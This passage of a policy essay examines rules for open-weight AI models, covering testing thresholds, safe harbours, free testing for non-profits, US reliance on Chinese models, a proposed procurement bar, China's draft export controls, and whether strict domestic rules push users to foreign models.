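The tools can also undermine each other. If the exemption covered liability as well as duties, a publisher whose model scored 25 on the cheap screening test would gain nothing from the thorough one, even if the cheap test had missed something. The package therefore leaves exempt publishers under ordinary negligence law and lets them earn the safe harbour by choosing to take the thorough test. Many volunteer publishers have too little to lose to bother, so the institute would need to test a few exempt models each year to see how often screening fails.

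Free tests would attract companies too. A company could pay a non-profit to publish its model, and so get a $200,000 test and a safe harbour at the taxpayer's expense. To prevent this, the institute could bill whoever paid for the training.

Underfunding would do more damage. If the institute can run 15 free tests a year and 25 non-profits apply each year, the queue grows by ten every year, while companies can hire private testers and get protection within weeks. A safe harbour meant for everyone would then mostly protect companies, and non-profits would have to wait or publish without the test.

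### Close to the limit

No test is exact. If scores vary around a model's true level with a standard deviation of three points, a model whose true level is 72 has about a 25 per cent chance of scoring below 70. If its publisher can test it three times and submit the lowest score, the chance rises to about 58 per cent. Testers should therefore register every attempt and use the average.

The limit at 30 needs different treatment, because a model that scores 31 is hardly more dangerous than one that scores 29, but its publisher must pay $30,000 more. Legislators could add the duties gradually, for example by requiring documentation at 30 and a system for handling reports of flaws at 45. Free testing has a similar problem, because a non-profit that earned its first $1,000 from hosting would lose free testing worth $200,000. It could instead pay a tenth of its income from the model towards the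 cost of the test. It would then pay $5,000 on an income of $50,000, and the full price only once it earned $2 million.

Gradual steps can't solve the problem of a model that crosses a limit after its weights are public. The non-profit's model gained 16 points after release. If that is typical, an open model that scores above 54 is likely to pass 70 eventually. Legislators could lower the upper limit to 54 for open weights and leave it at 70 for hosted models, which a company can withdraw. But this would have denied the non-profit protection when nothing suggested that its model was dangerous, and it would also deny protection to publishers whose models never pass 70.

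An exempt model can also cross the lower limit. If a volunteers' model rises from 22 to 45, its publishers gain duties towards a project they may have abandoned. The law could let them meet those duties by posting a warning and passing future reports to the institute.

### Weights from another country

All of this assumes that the country's courts can reach the publisher. A foreign developer with no staff or property in the country can ignore a judgment against it, so it has no use for a safe harbour or for an exemption from duties that nobody can enforce. A large company such as Alibaba, which does business around the world, has more to lose by ignoring a judgment.

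Public testing does reach foreign models, because anyone can download the weights. By August 2026, CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open models, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes extending the White House's voluntary review to open models. A Chinese developer would have little reason to submit a model before release, but the reviewers could still test it afterwards and warn people.

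### What American companies are using

American law has more power over businesses that use foreign models. On 20 November 2026 two Republicans, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on such use. They chair the House committees on China and homeland security, which had questioned three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the answers:

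- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Replacing one of them could take six months, but it could give up most of its other uses almost immediately.
- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public found out only because an independent developer recognised it.

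Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, cites two broader measures from the report. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models. In an independent ranking, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

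The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) compare these models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove, because anyone can adapt and rename them. Composer 2 supports their point that such models are hard to trace. DoorDash's answer weakens the comparison, since a company that can switch most of its models almost at once can replace them more easily than a carrier can replace Huawei radios on its towers.

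### The procurement bar and support for American models

The report makes 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists among them a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the bar on federal work would allow narrow waivers. The chairmen also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, because officials could hardly enforce the bar without one.

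A bar on procuring Chinese models would also need a rule for deciding which models are Chinese. Composer 2 could be considered Chinese, because its base came from Moonshot, or American, because Anysphere trained it further. If a Chinese base were enough to make a model Chinese, the bar would cover Composer 2. Under a rule like the European Commission's one-third threshold, the answer would depend on how much training Anysphere added.

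The bar could reduce the government's dependence on Chinese developers and its exposure to hidden faults in their models. It would not stop criminals from misusing the models, because it covers only federal contracts. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the chairmen cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model. The bar would not have kept the attacker from getting that model.

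The chairmen's other main proposal is to support American open models. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, reports that they want the government to give developers of such models access to federal computing and to buy their products. It also says the administration is considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

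This support could strengthen the package if Congress required developers that want federal computing time to submit their models for the thorough test and publish only those below the upper limit. The Manhattan Institute would instead reward releases with antitrust protection. Computing time seems the simpler incentive, because it helps small developers that have no rivals to cooperate with. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that developing safer open models should be a national priority. A safer American model would help honest businesses if it matched the Chinese models on price and quality, but attackers could keep using the less safe models.

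### China's draft export controls

Whether foreign weights remain available depends partly on the Chinese government. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers.

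New open-source releases would still need a licence. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, explain that these releases would qualify for automatic licences, which officials would grant almost as soon as a developer applied. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app or an API would not.

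The draft would ban exports of some technologies, including AI that generates and alters malicious code, and restrict exports of others, including AI that helps find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. An automatic licence presumably helps only with restricted technologies, since the government doesn't license banned exports. It is less clear how officials would classify a general model such as Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which is good at hacking but has many other uses. If they only restricted it, its developer could probably still publish the weights.

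The exclusion for public technology has the same weakness as the White House's exemption for open models, because releasing the weights permanently removes them from the controls. For now, developers must register before they license listed technology for use abroad. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said officials would remove outdated technologies from the list, so controls on older models might loosen over time.

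The draft suggests that Beijing wants to keep exporting open models while gaining the power to stop particular ones. Beijing may use that power. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

### Do strict rules at home only move users abroad?

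Some people argue that strict domestic rules are pointless because users will download Chinese models instead. The House report gives this argument some support. Companies chose Chinese models for their price, performance and flexibility, and DoorDash could change most of its models almost immediately. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were also Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post.

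But these companies adopted Chinese models before Congress had passed any of its frontier safety bills, so regulation can't explain much of the shift. The evidence shows that users can switch, but not how many would do so because of a particular rule. The number probably depends on how much the rule costs developers. A $200,000 test adds 1 per cent to the cost of a model that took $20 million to train, so it is unlikely to lose the developer many customers. A rule that stopped American developers from publishing weights would leave only foreign models for everyone who wanted open weights.

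Banning the foreign models as well would close that route for law-abiding businesses. But Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation.

Others draw the opposite conclusion, that a foreign developer's dangerous release doesn't excuse another one at home. Suppose attackers would use a new American open model in 50 successful attacks a year. If they would have carried out 45 of them anyway with a Chinese model, the American release adds five. If the American model is clearly better and only 20 would have succeeded without it, it adds 30.

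Both arguments depend on how easily people can substitute one model for another. Anyone who expects businesses to switch easily to Chinese models should expect attackers to do the same, in which case an American release of similar ability adds little danger. Strict rules therefore achieve least for models that foreign developers have already matched and most for a model ahead of every open rival, because attackers can't download an equivalent. Honest users can't either, so they lose more from the delay and can't avoid it by choosing a foreign model.

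That lead may last only months. The House chairmen cite an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But five months is within the four-to-seven-month lag that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July, so the finding shows that a short gap remains. A strict rule for frontier models could still give defenders a few months to repair their systems.

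The foreign supply could also shrink. If Beijing stopped developers from exporting China's strongest new models, an American developer could no longer defend its next release by pointing to a Chinese equivalent. Existing weights would still circulate, though, and China has many developers. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that even Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, has published the weights of some of its leading ones.

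Legislators might be tempted to raise the package's upper limit whenever a stronger foreign model appeared. If they did, Chinese developers would in effect set the American safety standard. A fixed limit would avoid that, though it would sometimes deny protection to an American model no more dangerous than one already online. The publisher could still release that model, subject to ordinary negligence law, unless officials blocked the release.
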